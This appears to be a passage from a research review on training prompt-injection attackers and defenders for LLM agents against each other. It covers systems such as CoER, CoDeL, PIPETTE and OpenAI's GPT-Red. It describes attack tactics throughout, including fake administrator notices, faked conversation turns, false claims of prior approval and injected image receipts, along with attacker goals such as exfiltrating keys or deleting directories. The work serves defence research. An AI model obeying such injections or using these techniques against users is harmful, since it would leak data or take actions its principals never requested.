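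Past opponents had a larger effect on the attackers. When an untrained defender reached an injection, the attacker trained without past opponents succeeded 57.4% of the time, and the one trained with both pools succeeded 65.7% of the time. The difference was much larger in ARLAS. With Gemma 3 12B as the agent, an attacker trained without past attackers made the untrained agent leak information in 11% of episodes, compared with 55% for an attacker from the full system. A likely reason is that a defender that still resists old attacks forces the attacker to find better ones.

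Wang, Li and colleagues also tested their agents against attackers from other training runs, much as Lanctot and colleagues did with agents trained to play laser tag. The figures are the share of episodes in which the agent leaked information.

| Agent | Attacker from the run without past attackers | Attacker from the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11% | 55% |
| Co-trained without past attackers | 10% | 41% |
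| Trained on attacks from a separate evolutionary search | 9% | 39% |
| Full system | 6% | 34% |

The full system's agent resisted the other run's attacker better than the agent trained with that attacker did. This is some evidence that it had not overfit to one opponent, although the two runs were trained in nearly the same way. But the agent co-trained without past attackers did no better than the agent trained on attacks from a separate search, so co-training alone gave no advantage. The full system's agent also leaked information in a third of the episodes against its own attacker, which is poor for a defence.

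Yang and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of a frozen and an evolving attacker. They trained their system with one side fixed at a time. Against AgentDojo's fixed set of attacks, ASR fell from 40.4% to 4.5% within three rounds and eventually reached zero, so the defender had little left to learn in later rounds. ASR fell more slowly when both sides changed, from 29.4% to 3.2% over ten rounds. When only the attacker changed, ASR rose from 27.3% to 66.2%, or to about 51% if the search ignored delay.

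With Qwen2.5-7B, the defender trained on the fixed set of attacks had an ASR of 9.7% on AgentDojo test tasks that neither defender had trained on, and the co-evolved defender had 4.2%. The co-evolved defender also had higher utility without an attack, at 77.9% against 70.4%. The first defender resisted every attack in the fixed set, but this did not make it secure on new tasks, even against attacks of the same kind. With Llama 3.1 8B, CoDeL's ASR was 5.1%. Three other defences had lower ASRs, including Meta SecAlign at 2.5%, but all three completed far fewer of the users' tasks.

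In the CoER run, the attack success rate (ASR) during co-training was a poor guide to the defender's progress. The ASR rose from 29.3% in the first quarter of the training records to 39.9% in the last quarter, and safe completion fell from 54.3% to 49.2%. The defender had become much harder for one fixed attacker to beat, but the attackers it trained against had improved faster.

### Learning from stronger models

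The supervised stage made by far the largest difference in CoER's test, and it relies on models that were already hard to attack. Against the same adaptive attacker, GLM-5.2 had an ASR of 0.4% and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 5.1%, without any training from Zhang and colleagues. The small defender's 0.2% therefore seems to come more from copying larger models' resistance than from co-evolution.

To test how much co-evolution contributed, Zhang and colleagues varied the model the defender started from (untrained or co-trained) and the attacks under which the larger models gave their demonstrations (fixed or from the co-trained attackers). They kept the larger models, the number of demonstrations and the amount of training the same.

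| Starting point | ASR after demonstrations under fixed attacks | ASR after demonstrations under co-trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 15.0% | 6.0% |
| Co-trained model | 9.0% | 0.3% |

Imitation without co-evolution reduced the attack success rate to 15.0%, lower than the 25.8% that co-training achieved alone. Co-evolution then improved on imitation by providing a better starting point and attacks for the demonstrations. In this experiment, co-evolution was more useful for producing training material than for teaching the defender directly through rewards.

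One reason may be that a reward at the end of a long task shows whether the defender succeeded, but not which of its twenty or so steps to change. A demonstration shows the correct step at each point, including how to use the genuine data in a contaminated email and ignore the rest.

Anyone with access to a stronger model can use this method to harden a small one. A company training the most resistant model available has no better model to copy. It could still train the model on its own successful runs, but Zhang and colleagues did not test whether a defender can improve as much that way.

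### Where the test attackers came from

The adaptive attacker in CoER's main test is a frozen copy of the attacker from CoER's own co-training run. It adapts its injections to each defender's actions, but its weights don't change, and it works under the same written instructions as in training, which list six kinds of injection that had worked before, such as a false administrator's notice or a fake error message. The final defender had trained against the attackers from that run and then on demonstrations made under their attacks, while the defender trained on fixed templates had no exposure to them. CoER's 0.2% result therefore comes from new tasks, but with a kind of attacker the final defender had already trained against.

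The results differ when the attacker was not trained with the defender. On the AgentLAB benchmark, GPT-5.4 wrote the injections and could revise each failed one once. CoER's training had not included the types of goal these attackers pursued, but it had included some of the simulated accounts and tools. The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of 949 pairs of a user task and an attacker's goal in which the attack succeeded.

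| Defender | ASR, CoER's own attacker | ASR, GPT-5.4 on AgentLAB |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.3% | 37.4% |
| Co-trained with past opponents | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| The same, followed by the supervised stage | 0.2% | 14.1% |

The supervised stage nearly eliminated successful attacks by CoER's own attacker, but successful attacks by GPT-5.4 fell only from 150 to 134. The untrained model was about equally vulnerable in both tests, so this gap shows overfitting to the attacker population, though the change of goals probably accounts for some of it. The test also allowed only one revision, and a more persistent attacker would probably have succeeded more often.

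Co-training cut ASR by more than half on AgentLAB, a larger improvement than the main results would suggest. The AgentLAB comparison left out the defender trained on fixed templates, so part of that gain may come from ordinary training on tasks that contain injections. The supervised stage also helped here, raising safe completion from 70.4% to 77.1%.

Results looked better on stored attacks from another benchmark, InjecAgent. With the benchmark's stronger wording, ASR was 22.7% for the untrained model, 17.4% after co-training and 2.0% after the supervised stage. None of these cases appeared in CoER's training, but they are static attacks. On InjecAgent alone, the supervised stage would seem to have generalized very well.

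Zhang and colleagues also tried to break the finished defender by freezing it and training their attacker further. The attacker never succeeded in more than 0.6% of the cases where the defender reached an injection. In the Go experiments, the same kind of test gave the last adversary a 42% win rate. But CoER's attacker started with a 0.4% success rate, which is close to disengagement. An attacker that begins with an unfamiliar strategy might do better, and the AgentLAB result suggests that such strategies exist. Two attempts each by four attackers from the training run succeeded in 5.0% of cases, compared with 0.3% for the first attempt alone.

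CoDeL's defender also faced three further sets of attacks, some much less familiar than others. The most demanding set comes from *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), which starts from existing injections and has Gemini 3.1 Pro improve them against a particular agent and defence. In each of six rounds, the model is given a ranked list of earlier attempts, suggests why they failed, and writes one new injection. The only feedback is how many times each attempt succeeded. The same injection has to work for several user requests, because a real attacker rarely knows what the user will ask.

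Against a GPT-4o-mini agent protected by PIGuard, AgentDojo's standard static attack never succeeded, while AutoDojo's injections succeeded in 28.0% of cases. AutoDojo's success rate was 17.3% when the user had named the action and all its details, and 54.2% when the user had told the agent to do whatever a document asked. In the second kind of task, an injection can look like another of the document's legitimate instructions, which makes it hard to detect for a filter that searches for suspicious instructions.

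CoDeL's ASR on AutoDojo was 8.1%, compared with 18.9% for Meta SecAlign, the next best defence that Yang and colleagues tested there. This is good evidence that co-evolved training can help against a different automated attacker. However, the rate was about twice CoDeL's 4.2% on AgentDojo, and six rounds is a short search. Ma and colleagues also released a library of finished injections, and replaying those would be an easier test than running the search again for each defence.

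On the second set, ASPI, CoDeL's ASR was 12.4%, and Meta SecAlign's was again the next lowest, at 17.5%. Yang and colleagues call ASPI an adaptive test, but *ASPI* (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, 2026) kept the content of each attack fixed and did not study attackers who adapt. Its novelty is where the injection appears. In 728 scenarios based on AgentDojo, the user leaves out a necessary detail, the agent asks for it, and the attacker's text arrives with the answer. Identical attacks were far more effective against some models when placed there. OpenAI's o3 followed 1.8% of them in ordinary tool results and 34.0% in answers to its own questions. ASPI therefore tests whether a defence works in an unfamiliar channel, where the agent has good reason to expect useful instructions.

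The third set, LatentDojo, came from CoDeL's own search. Yang and colleagues collected its 132 attacks from the run in which only the attacker evolved. The defender had not trained on these attacks, but its training attacks came from the same search, which used the same model to write them and started from the same 20 hand-written patterns. CoDeL had the lowest ASR of the defences tested, as one would expect given this similarity, so the result is only weak evidence of how it would perform against attackers who work differently.

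*AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter web agent on simulated pages generated by another model, and the agent then faced an even stronger outside attacker. During training, a third model invented new tasks that the agent could solve about half the time. The training attacker earned a reward only if a run that succeeded without an injection failed when replayed with one, so it got no credit for the agent's own mistakes. The experimenters measured how often the agent completed the user's task, not how often it carried out an attacker's goal.

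Training raised the completion rate on attacked tasks from 48.1% to 57.5% against the attackers from the training run. Against Kimi-K3, a much larger model that was not used in training, the rate rose from 23.0% to 30.7%. Some of the protection carried over to the new attacker, but nearly 70% of the tasks it attacked still failed.

Much of this gain may come from the agent becoming more capable, not better at recognizing attacks. Completion against the training attackers had already reached about 54% by the end of the first stage, which contained no injections. Yet leaving out that stage reduced the final figure by only 0.4 points, so training with attacks could produce nearly the same gain by itself. All the attacks took place on simulated pages, and Hashmi and colleagues did not check whether each task was still possible after the injection.

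### Prompts and jailbreaks

AEGIS (2025) co-evolves an attacker and a defender by improving their prompts against each other, without changing the models' weights. Because the defence is a prompt, a developer can read it and replace it without retraining a model.

Other groups use the same design against jailbreaks. In *MAGIC* (2026), an attacker learns to rewrite requests to deceive the defender, while the defender learns to recognize and refuse them. Self-RedTeam, the system behind Liu and colleagues' equilibrium argument, trains attacker and defender through self-play. In a 2025 talk on this kind of training, *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, Jaques reported 95% fewer harmful outputs with a 5% increase in refusals.

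These results can't be applied directly to indirect injection, where refusing the user's request doesn't solve the problem. When Zhang and colleagues tested MAGIC's defender as an agent, their adaptive attacker succeeded 18.6% of the time, less often than against untrained Qwen3.5-9B. But the MAGIC defender completed only 25.5% of tasks without an attack, compared with 77.9% for the untrained Qwen model. MAGIC's defender was built on an older and smaller model, so its refusal training may not be the main cause of this gap.

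For the four systems that train agents against indirect injection, the least familiar attacks were either generated by other language models or taken from a stored set. None of the experiments had people attack the finished defender.

| System | Attacker in training | Most novel test on which training helped | Result | Live human attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARLAS | Co-trained model and all its past versions | AgentDojo, after training on other web tasks | Lower ASR than the untrained model | None |
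| CoER | Co-trained model, a pool of past versions and fixed templates | GPT-5.4 with one revision, on AgentLAB | ASR per case fell from 37.4% to 14.1% | None |
| CoDeL | Tree search, with a fixed model writing the injections | AutoDojo, with injections optimized by Gemini 3.1 Pro | ASR of 8.1%, against 18.9% for the next best defence | None |
| AdvSim2Real | Co-trained model and its earlier attacks | Kimi-K3, on simulated web pages | Task completion under attack rose from 23.0% to 30.7% | None |

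## Experiments on the number and the variety of training attacks

In the six-strategy example, training on one new strategy protected the defender better than training on any number of rewordings of old ones. He et al. tested a similar comparison with real models. They ran different automated attackers against the same models, trained a separate defender on each attacker's successful injections, and compared the defenders on attacks that none of the attackers had written.

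### More attacks and a weaker defender

The first two attackers that He and colleagues used were RL-Hammer (Wen et al., 2025) and the system from *PISmith* (Yin, Geng et al., 2026). Both learn to write injections by reinforcement learning. They ran each attacker for 250 steps on 560 pairs of a user task and an attacker's goal, all from AgentDyn. The targets were two fixed models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B.

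PISmith did far better than RL-Hammer on Qwen3-4B. It succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the pairs and produced 7,132 successful injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282, although it generated twice as many candidates (32,000 against 16,000). The two were closer on Llama, where PISmith succeeded on 27.32% of the pairs with 1,783 successful injections, and RL-Hammer succeeded on 25.18% with 1,671.

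The experimenters then trained defenders on each collection in two ways, by reinforcement learning with the product reward and by imitation. In imitation, the defender learns to take the same steps on a contaminated task that the original model took on the clean version.

The test used 40 pairs from AgentDojo and three attacks that were not used in training. ChatInject is a static attack that imitates the formatting a chat program uses to mark who is speaking. TAP and a genetic search are adaptive attacks in which one small language model rewrites the injection and another scores the attempts, with up to about 250 attempts per pair. The worst-case ASR is the share of pairs broken by the most successful of the three attacks.

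| Model and training method | Worst-case ASR, trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Worst-case ASR, trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% |

The more successful attacker produced the more vulnerable defender in three of the four settings. But each pair counts for 2.5 percentage points, so three of the four differences amount to only one or two pairs. The largest difference is 19 broken pairs against 11, and chance would produce a gap that big about one time in ten if the two defenders were equally vulnerable. The pairs also aren't a random sample, because He and colleagues chose ones on which a static attack had already beaten the undefended Qwen3-4B. All ten Slack pairs give the attacker the same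 goal. The results make it hard to believe that PISmith's 2,850 extra injections on Qwen3-4B added much to the defender's training, but they don't establish that PISmith's attacks are worse training material.

Two other experiments, as summarised in *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), support the same conclusion. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), adding machine-written attacks that mostly followed two templates to the training data raised the attack success rate on an unseen family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%. *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, a 2026 paper on jailbreaks by Dabas and colleagues, separated number from variety more cleanly by keeping the amount of training data fixed. Defenders resisted unseen jailbreaks better when that data covered more techniques.

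### Why attackers repeat themselves

Rewarding an attacker only for success invites mode collapse. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the narrowing in three runs that trained a jailbreak attacker and a defender together. The measure uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, so that similar texts lie close together:

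diversity retained = average distance between the trained attacker's attacks / average distance between the untrained attacker's attacks

Both averages compare attacks that pursue the same harmful request. After 24 updates to the attacker and 12 to the defender, the spread in the three runs was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 times its starting value. Over the same updates, the attackers' success rate against the original defender rose by between 58 and 81 percentage points. In two runs, the spread grew to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting value before falling.

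Training against a changing defender did not keep these attackers varied. Wallace and colleagues train their attacker against many defenders at once to keep it from collapsing to a single style.

A strong defence can reduce the variety of attacks that an attacker learns. Yin and colleagues explain that when nearly every attempt fails, the attacker copies a handful of early successes and stops exploring before it has found anything that works widely. PISmith counters this by rewarding less predictable word choices whenever the attacker becomes too predictable, and by giving rare successes several times their normal weight. This helps it break strong defences, as intended. But an attacker can vary its wording without finding a new strategy, and the reward for unpredictable wording shrinks once successes become common.

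RL-Hammer's developers tried rewarding the attacker for texts that shared few phrases or had distant embeddings. The attacker earned this reward, according to He and colleagues, by changing capitals and wording or by putting irrelevant text in front of the same trick. Comparing whole texts is also misleading when the attacks have different targets, because different email addresses and account numbers can make two copies of one strategy look unrelated.

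OpenAI had run into this earlier. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, had an attacker write a series of attacks for each goal and rewarded each new one for differing from its predecessors:

diversity reward = 1 − similarity to the most similar earlier attack

Before comparing two attacks, the researchers removed the part of each embedding that reflected the attacker's goal, so that mostly style remained. They also penalized long attacks, because the attacker had learned to make its attacks look different by padding them. In tests of indirect injection against GPT-4 Turbo, restricting the comparison to style raised style diversity from 0.50 to 0.62 and lowered the success rate from 42% to 35%, though results varied a lot between runs. In the jailbreak tests, an attacker rewarded almost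 entirely for success succeeded 96% of the time, with a style diversity of 0.05. An older method that also rewarded diversity reached a style diversity of 0.21, but its attacks looked "fairly uniform to the human eye". The researchers did not train a defender on any of these attacks.

Damianakis and Psounis count strategies directly, using a published catalogue of 34 injection techniques. The attacker CtH, trained by reinforcement learning against increasingly robust models, broke 84.1% of 949 AgentDojo scenarios with Qwen3.6-35B as the agent. More than 99% of its successful injections included some claim of authority. Another attacker, AutoPI, writes an injection for every technique in the catalogue and then reworks the ones that fail. With the same amount of compute, it broke only 42.9% of the scenarios, but its successes used 31 of the 34 techniques, compared with 21 for CtH. This count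 favours AutoPI because AutoPI writes its attacks from the same catalogue used to score them. AutoPI still led, by a smaller margin, when the comparison used equal numbers of successes. Damianakis and Psounis did not train a defender either, so their results do not show whether AutoPI's attacks would make better training material.

### Rewarding strategies the attacker has not used

PIPETTE includes an attacker that earns extra reward for strategies missing from its own record. The method adapts the one that Dabas and colleagues used for jailbreaks, and works as follows:

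1. A small language model reads each successful injection and explains how it redirects the agent, leaving out the details of the task. An injection that combines several tricks gets several explanations.
2. An embedding model turns each explanation into a list of numbers.
3. An algorithm learns a dictionary of 32 basic strategies, chosen so that a weighted sum of a few of them comes close to each explanation. It minimizes ½ × (squared error) + α × (sum of the absolute weights), where a larger α forces it to use fewer strategies per explanation.
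4. A language model gives each basic strategy a name and a description.
5. When the attacker writes a new injection, the system looks up the basic strategies that best reproduce its explanations. Another language model grades from 1 to 5 how fully they account for the way the injection works. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and averaged over the explanations, the grade becomes the explainability score, ES.
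6. Every 25 training steps, the system rebuilds the dictionary. It keeps the old explanations and adds those of successful injections that scored below 0.5.

The extra reward is

coverage reward = A × (1 − ES)

where A is 1 if the injection succeeded and 0 if it failed. Suppose an injection pretends that the user's task is finished, which the dictionary covers completely (1), and adds an unfamiliar trick that it covers poorly (0.25). ES is then 0.625, and the coverage reward is 0.375. A rewording of the first trick alone would earn nothing, and so would a string of nonsense, because it would fail. Keeping the old explanations stops the attacker from collecting the reward again by returning to a strategy it had dropped.

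PIPETTE calculates one advantage for success and another for coverage, and gives coverage half the weight. Suppose the attacker writes six injections for one task. Four succeed with a familiar strategy, one succeeds with a new strategy, and one fails.

| Injection | Advantage for success | Advantage for coverage | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar strategy, succeeded | +0.45 | −0.45 | +0.22 |
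| New strategy, succeeded | +0.45 | +2.24 | +1.57 |
| Failed | −2.24 | −0.45 | −2.46 |

The new success counts for about seven times as much as each of the other four, until the next rebuild adds it to the dictionary. If the attacker were trained on success alone, all five would count equally.

### What the variety was worth

To see whether this worked, He and colleagues built dictionaries from each attacker's successful attacks at nine points in its training and measured how well the dictionaries explained ChatInject attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's score stopped rising, or fell, after the first 50 steps. PIPETTE's score eventually reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama.

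These scores are a rough guide at best. Nobody has checked the grading model against human judgement, and PIPETTE's attacker trained on rewards from the same kind of grader. PISmith's score also fell as its collection of attacks grew, although a growing collection can't lose a strategy it already contains. He et al. suspect that repeated attacks take up too many of the dictionary's 32 entries, leaving too few for rarer strategies.

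Training defenders on the attacks is a better test. PIPETTE's attacker succeeded on 70.54% of the training pairs on Qwen3-4B and collected 8,299 injections. On Llama, it succeeded on 41.07% and collected 2,112. The next table gives results for the same two training methods as before. Without training, benign utility was 61.9% for Qwen3-4B and 40.2% for Llama.

| Model and training method | Worst-case ASR, PIPETTE's attacks | Benign utility, RL-Hammer's attacks | Benign utility, PISmith's attacks | Benign utility, PIPETTE's attacks |
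|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 20.0% | 54.6% | 60.8% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 2.5% | 49.5% | 53.6% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10.0% | 29.9% | 25.8% | 35.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 5.0% | 15.5% | 16.5% | 29.9% |

Training on PIPETTE's attacks gave the lowest ASR in all four settings, 7.5 to 15 percentage points below the better of the other two collections. Each difference amounts to only three to six of the 40 pairs, but the direction was consistent, and the agents' greater resistance did not come from doing less work.

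It is less clear that the variety of strategies explains the result. PIPETTE's collection was also the largest, so this comparison, unlike the jailbreak experiment, did not hold the number of attacks fixed. Its attacker also trained on twelve pairs per step, compared with four for the other two. Over the whole run, it trained on each pair about five times on average, compared with fewer than two times for the others. Its injections may therefore have exposed the defender to more tasks as well as more strategies. Running the same attacker without the coverage reward would help separate these effects, but the published ablations, which remove one component at a time, change only the defender's training. He and colleagues acknowledge the differences in size and sampling, and don't present poor coverage as the sole cause of the weaker defences.

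The training method mattered at least as much as the choice of attacks. With PISmith's attacks, Qwen3-4B had a worst-case ASR of 47.5% after reinforcement learning and 12.5% after imitation, a wider gap than any between attack collections. Imitation gave both lower ASR and lower benign utility in all six comparisons. Some of the reduction in ASR may have come from agents being less able to complete tasks at all, since the Llama agent trained by imitation on RL-Hammer's attacks completed only 15.5% of ordinary tasks.

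### Resisting without giving up the task

PIPETTE also has its own method for training the defender, which is meant to avoid this loss of utility. The agent first learns to write out two checks before it acts: whether the text it has just read contains an instruction, and whether each action it plans serves the user's request. The method then scores individual tokens (words or pieces of words) as well as the final outcome. During training the developer knows exactly where the injection is, and can ask how likely the model would have been to write each token if someone had told it to ignore the injection, or to obey it:

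token score = ln(probability if told to ignore it / probability if told to obey it)

A token with probabilities of 80% and 20% scores ln 4, or about +1.39, and one with the probabilities reversed scores −1.39. The scores are scaled and added to the ordinary advantage, so the agent can learn which parts of a long run helped the attacker.

He and colleagues added these components one at a time on Qwen3-4B, always training on PIPETTE's attacks. They measured ASR and utility under attack on 420 AgentDojo pairs with ChatInject injections.

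| Training of the defender | ASR | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 31.9% | 61.9% |
| Outcome reward only | 3.6% | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| With the two checks | 2.4% | 56.9% | 60.8% |
| With the checks and token scores | 1.4% | 58.1% | 65.0% |

Training on the attacks with an ordinary outcome reward produced nearly all the fall in ASR, and the refinements mainly helped the agent complete its tasks. However, ChatInject is an easy test. An agent trained with the outcome reward alone had a worst-case ASR of 20% on the 40 preselected pairs. The experimenters also did not try the refinements on RL-Hammer's or PISmith's attacks, which would have shown how much a better training method can compensate for a narrower collection of attacks.

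The complete system's average ASR against five kinds of static attack on AgentDojo was below 0.5% on three models and 2.2% on a fourth, GPT-OSS-20B. But static attacks barely distinguished it from earlier defences. On Qwen3.6-27B, the average was 0.48% for PIPETTE and 0.52% for SecOPD, which trains an agent to behave as it would have without the injection. The adaptive searches, run on the 40 pairs, found a clear difference between them.

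| Model | Defence | ASR, TAP | ASR, genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | OpenAI's own training only | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% |

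Benign utility stayed within about one point of the original on the two larger models. Under the adaptive attacks, Qwen3.6-27B completed between 87.5% and 90% of user tasks, down from 97.5%.

The attackers in this test were weak by current standards. In both searches, a model with 4 billion parameters wrote the injections, without any instructions aimed at PIPETTE. The training and test tasks also shared some tools and attacker goals, because AgentDyn extends AgentDojo. He and colleagues did not run their own attacker against the hardened agents. They expected that an attacker starting from the original model might succeed too rarely to learn anything, which is the disengagement problem again.

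### Whether people invent strategies or recombine them

A defender trained against a wide range of attack strategies should do well against human attackers if they mostly rework those strategies. There is good evidence that successful attacks have a lot in common.

In the AgentBeats contest, run by Lambda and UC Berkeley, 22 teams each built an attacking agent and a defending agent, all running on GPT-OSS-20B. Attackers could revise their text after each round, while defenders kept no memory between rounds. Jain presented findings from the contest at ICLR 2026 in *Securing Agents in the Wild*. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* analyses 1,433 winning attacks from 21 scenarios that the teams had not seen in advance. Four forms of attack accounted for 664 of these wins (46%) and succeeded in 14 of the 21 scenarios. One form, which cites an earlier approval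 that was never given, worked against an agent that handled expense claims and another that reordered industrial supplies.

The final round also changed the rankings. One team, whose attacker identified the scenario and then used a specialized attack, fell at least 13 places on the new scenarios. Another team, whose attacker chose from a general list of tricks, rose at least 13. But the other six of the ten attack clusters that Lambda found each appeared in only one scenario, so a defender can't rely on the common forms alone. The attacks also came from human-designed agents, which may repeat themselves more than people do.

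Attacks that people wrote show similar overlap. In Gray Swan's public contest, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) found 63 almost identical successful submissions, which together worked on 21 of the 41 target behaviours and across nine models. Most of the attacks in that analysis had succeeded against less robust models, on which a stock trick is more likely to work. Damianakis and Psounis cite their own earlier survey, in which the typical hand-written injection combined three techniques. People who faced a live defence relied much more on disguised formatting, obscured text and social pressure than the attacks in standard benchmarks do.

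Even if people mostly recombine known techniques, a defender has many combinations to resist. A catalogue of 34 techniques allows 561 pairs and 5,984 sets of three, and a defender that resists each technique alone may still fail against a combination. In one AgentBeats match, the defender had to decide whether to accept a weak research paper. It resisted both a polite argument and a bare command disguised as a system message. In the tenth round, the attacker repeated the command with a plausible reason and the name of a suitable committee, and the defender accepted the paper.

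Wording can matter even within one strategy. About 9% of the winning attacks in AgentBeats were nearly identical to an attack that failed, sometimes differing by one word. Some of these differences in outcome may be due to chance, since a language model can respond differently to the same text on different runs. Chance is a less likely explanation for Google DeepMind's figures for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Damianakis and Psounis quote. An adaptive attacker with 150 attempts succeeded in 40% of scenarios when it could use any technique, and in 64% when it had to fake turns in the conversation. The unrestricted attacker could have faked turns too, so it evidently missed attacks that used this technique. A defender therefore needs many attacks within each strategy as well as many strategies.

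None of this rules out really new strategies, which the ring attack on KataGo seems to have been. Researchers build their catalogues from past attacks, and with enough categories they can describe almost any attack as a combination of old parts. A fairer test would follow the rule Pendlebury and colleagues set for malware and build the dictionary only from injections written before a certain date. It would then measure how much of later human-written attacks the dictionary explains, and whether defenders fail more often on the part it doesn't explain.

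## GPT-Red: self-play at the scale of a production model

GPT-Red is the largest published attempt to train an attacker and its defenders together. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, to write prompt injections. The training took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6, which comes in three versions called Sol, Terra and Luna.

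The defenders in the small experiments trained on a few hundred or a few thousand tasks, against attackers of limited ability. Too little training may explain why some of them failed against unfamiliar attacks, but it would be a much less plausible explanation if GPT-5.6 failed.

### What the attacker can see and change

In each training scenario, GPT-Red may alter one tool response or a few files. For example, it can replace one search result when the defender searches the web, or add or edit a downloaded market report when the defender is making slides. It can't change AGENTS.md, the file where a user leaves standing instructions for a coding agent, because an outsider normally couldn't either. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text that its injection will replace. Its goals include stealing simulated private data, getting the agent to run untrusted code, and deleting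 a directory.

Some scenarios also limit the injection's length or require it to match the tool's normal output format. Language models and ordinary code check every attack against these rules.

OpenAI adapted most of the scenarios from tasks it already used to train its models' abilities. They cover web browsing, email and calendars, software functions defined by outside developers, and coding. Reusing these tasks saves work and lets defenders practise resisting attacks on the kinds of task they will later do for users. In some scenarios the injection has to be an image, which GPT-Red makes with an image generator. One was a convincing coffee-shop receipt with a false web address printed on it.

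In the direct scenarios, the developer gives the defender a rule, such as never revealing a PIN or never using a certain word. GPT-Red writes a lower-authority message to try to make the defender break the rule, and a program checks whether the defender broke it.

### Trying out drafts

GPT-Red writes each draft to a file and calls a tool that tests it on the defender. The tool inserts the draft in the permitted place, runs the defender, and returns a record of what the defender did. It often adds the probability the defender gave to each token, along with comments from language models acting as judges. A failed draft can therefore be informative, for instance if it made the harmful action more likely than the previous draft.

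The attacker can also write programs that test many variants at once. In one direct scenario, the defender had to report the first European car brand in the attacker's message. GPT-Red mentioned Audi and then BMW, but labelled only the part with BMW as the attacker's message. It tried five versions of the labels, five times each. Four versions produced the wrong answer, BMW, every time, and the fifth produced it once. GPT-Red submitted one of the four, and the attack worked. In another scenario, it worked out a secret PIN by narrowing down the possibilities over a series of queries.

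To measure what the tool adds, Wallace and colleagues compared an untrained attacker that made each attempt independently with the same attacker when it saw the result of each attempt before writing the next. Both had the same number of queries. The attacker broke more scenarios when it saw the results, especially when it had many queries.

Most real attackers get much less feedback than this. Someone who sends a malicious email to a company's agent may never learn what the agent did, let alone how close it came to obeying.

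### The seven steps

Each round of training runs as follows:

1. The training program picks a task and one of several defender models.
2. It picks a place for the injection and a goal for the attacker, such as posting a secret key to a web address.
3. GPT-Red tests drafts on the defender and submits one. The program discards the test runs.
4. The program checks that the attack and the scenario are valid. An invalid attack earns 0.
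5. It inserts the attack, and the defender carries on with its task from that point.
6. It scores whether the attacker reached its goal and whether the defender completed the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both the attacker and the defender.

Wallace and colleagues studied this loop in smaller runs, using direct injections and a smaller GPT-5 model as the defender. The attack success rate (ASR) in training rose when the attacker found a new strategy and dipped when the defender learned to resist it. The attacker began with crude attempts to override earlier instructions and later used more elaborate deceptions. To check whether it was cycling through old strategies, the researchers matched saved versions of the attacker with saved versions of the defender from different points in the run. Later attackers did better against nearly every version of the defender, so the attacker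 was improving rather than cycling.

Defenders trained against a learning attacker improved faster and ended up more robust to direct injections left out of training than defenders trained against a fixed language model, whether or not that model could test its drafts. But the fixed models had no training as attackers, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of a skilled attacker from the benefit of one that keeps changing with the defender. A fairer comparison would use an attacker that was trained and then frozen, which is roughly what GPT-5.6 faced.

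When Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker alone, it improved mainly against the defender it was practising on and did worse against others. It was also more likely to settle on a few strategies. They don't publish the results of these runs, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Mode collapse occurred with a single defender even though that defender was learning too. The many defenders that replaced it work best if they resist different attacks, so that no single attack beats them all. In one early run, the attacker faced nine frozen defenders. Many of the attacks that had worked on one defender failed when replayed against the other eight. This suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses, even though none of the defenders were learning.

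Failure to transfer is only indirect evidence of different strategies, though. In the AgentBeats contest, winning and losing attacks sometimes differed by only one word, so two attacks that work on different models may still share a strategy. Wallace and colleagues judged the variety of GPT-Red's attacks by reading them, and did not count strategies as Damianakis and Psounis did. The published examples of GPT-Red's attacks do use several disguises, including a false system rule, a planning note apparently written by the model itself, and an error message from a software check.

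### GPT-Red against new targets

The best test of GPT-Red as an attacker uses a copy of the scenarios from Gray Swan's 2025 contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. The scenarios and goals differ from those GPT-Red trained on. In its announcement of the model, OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

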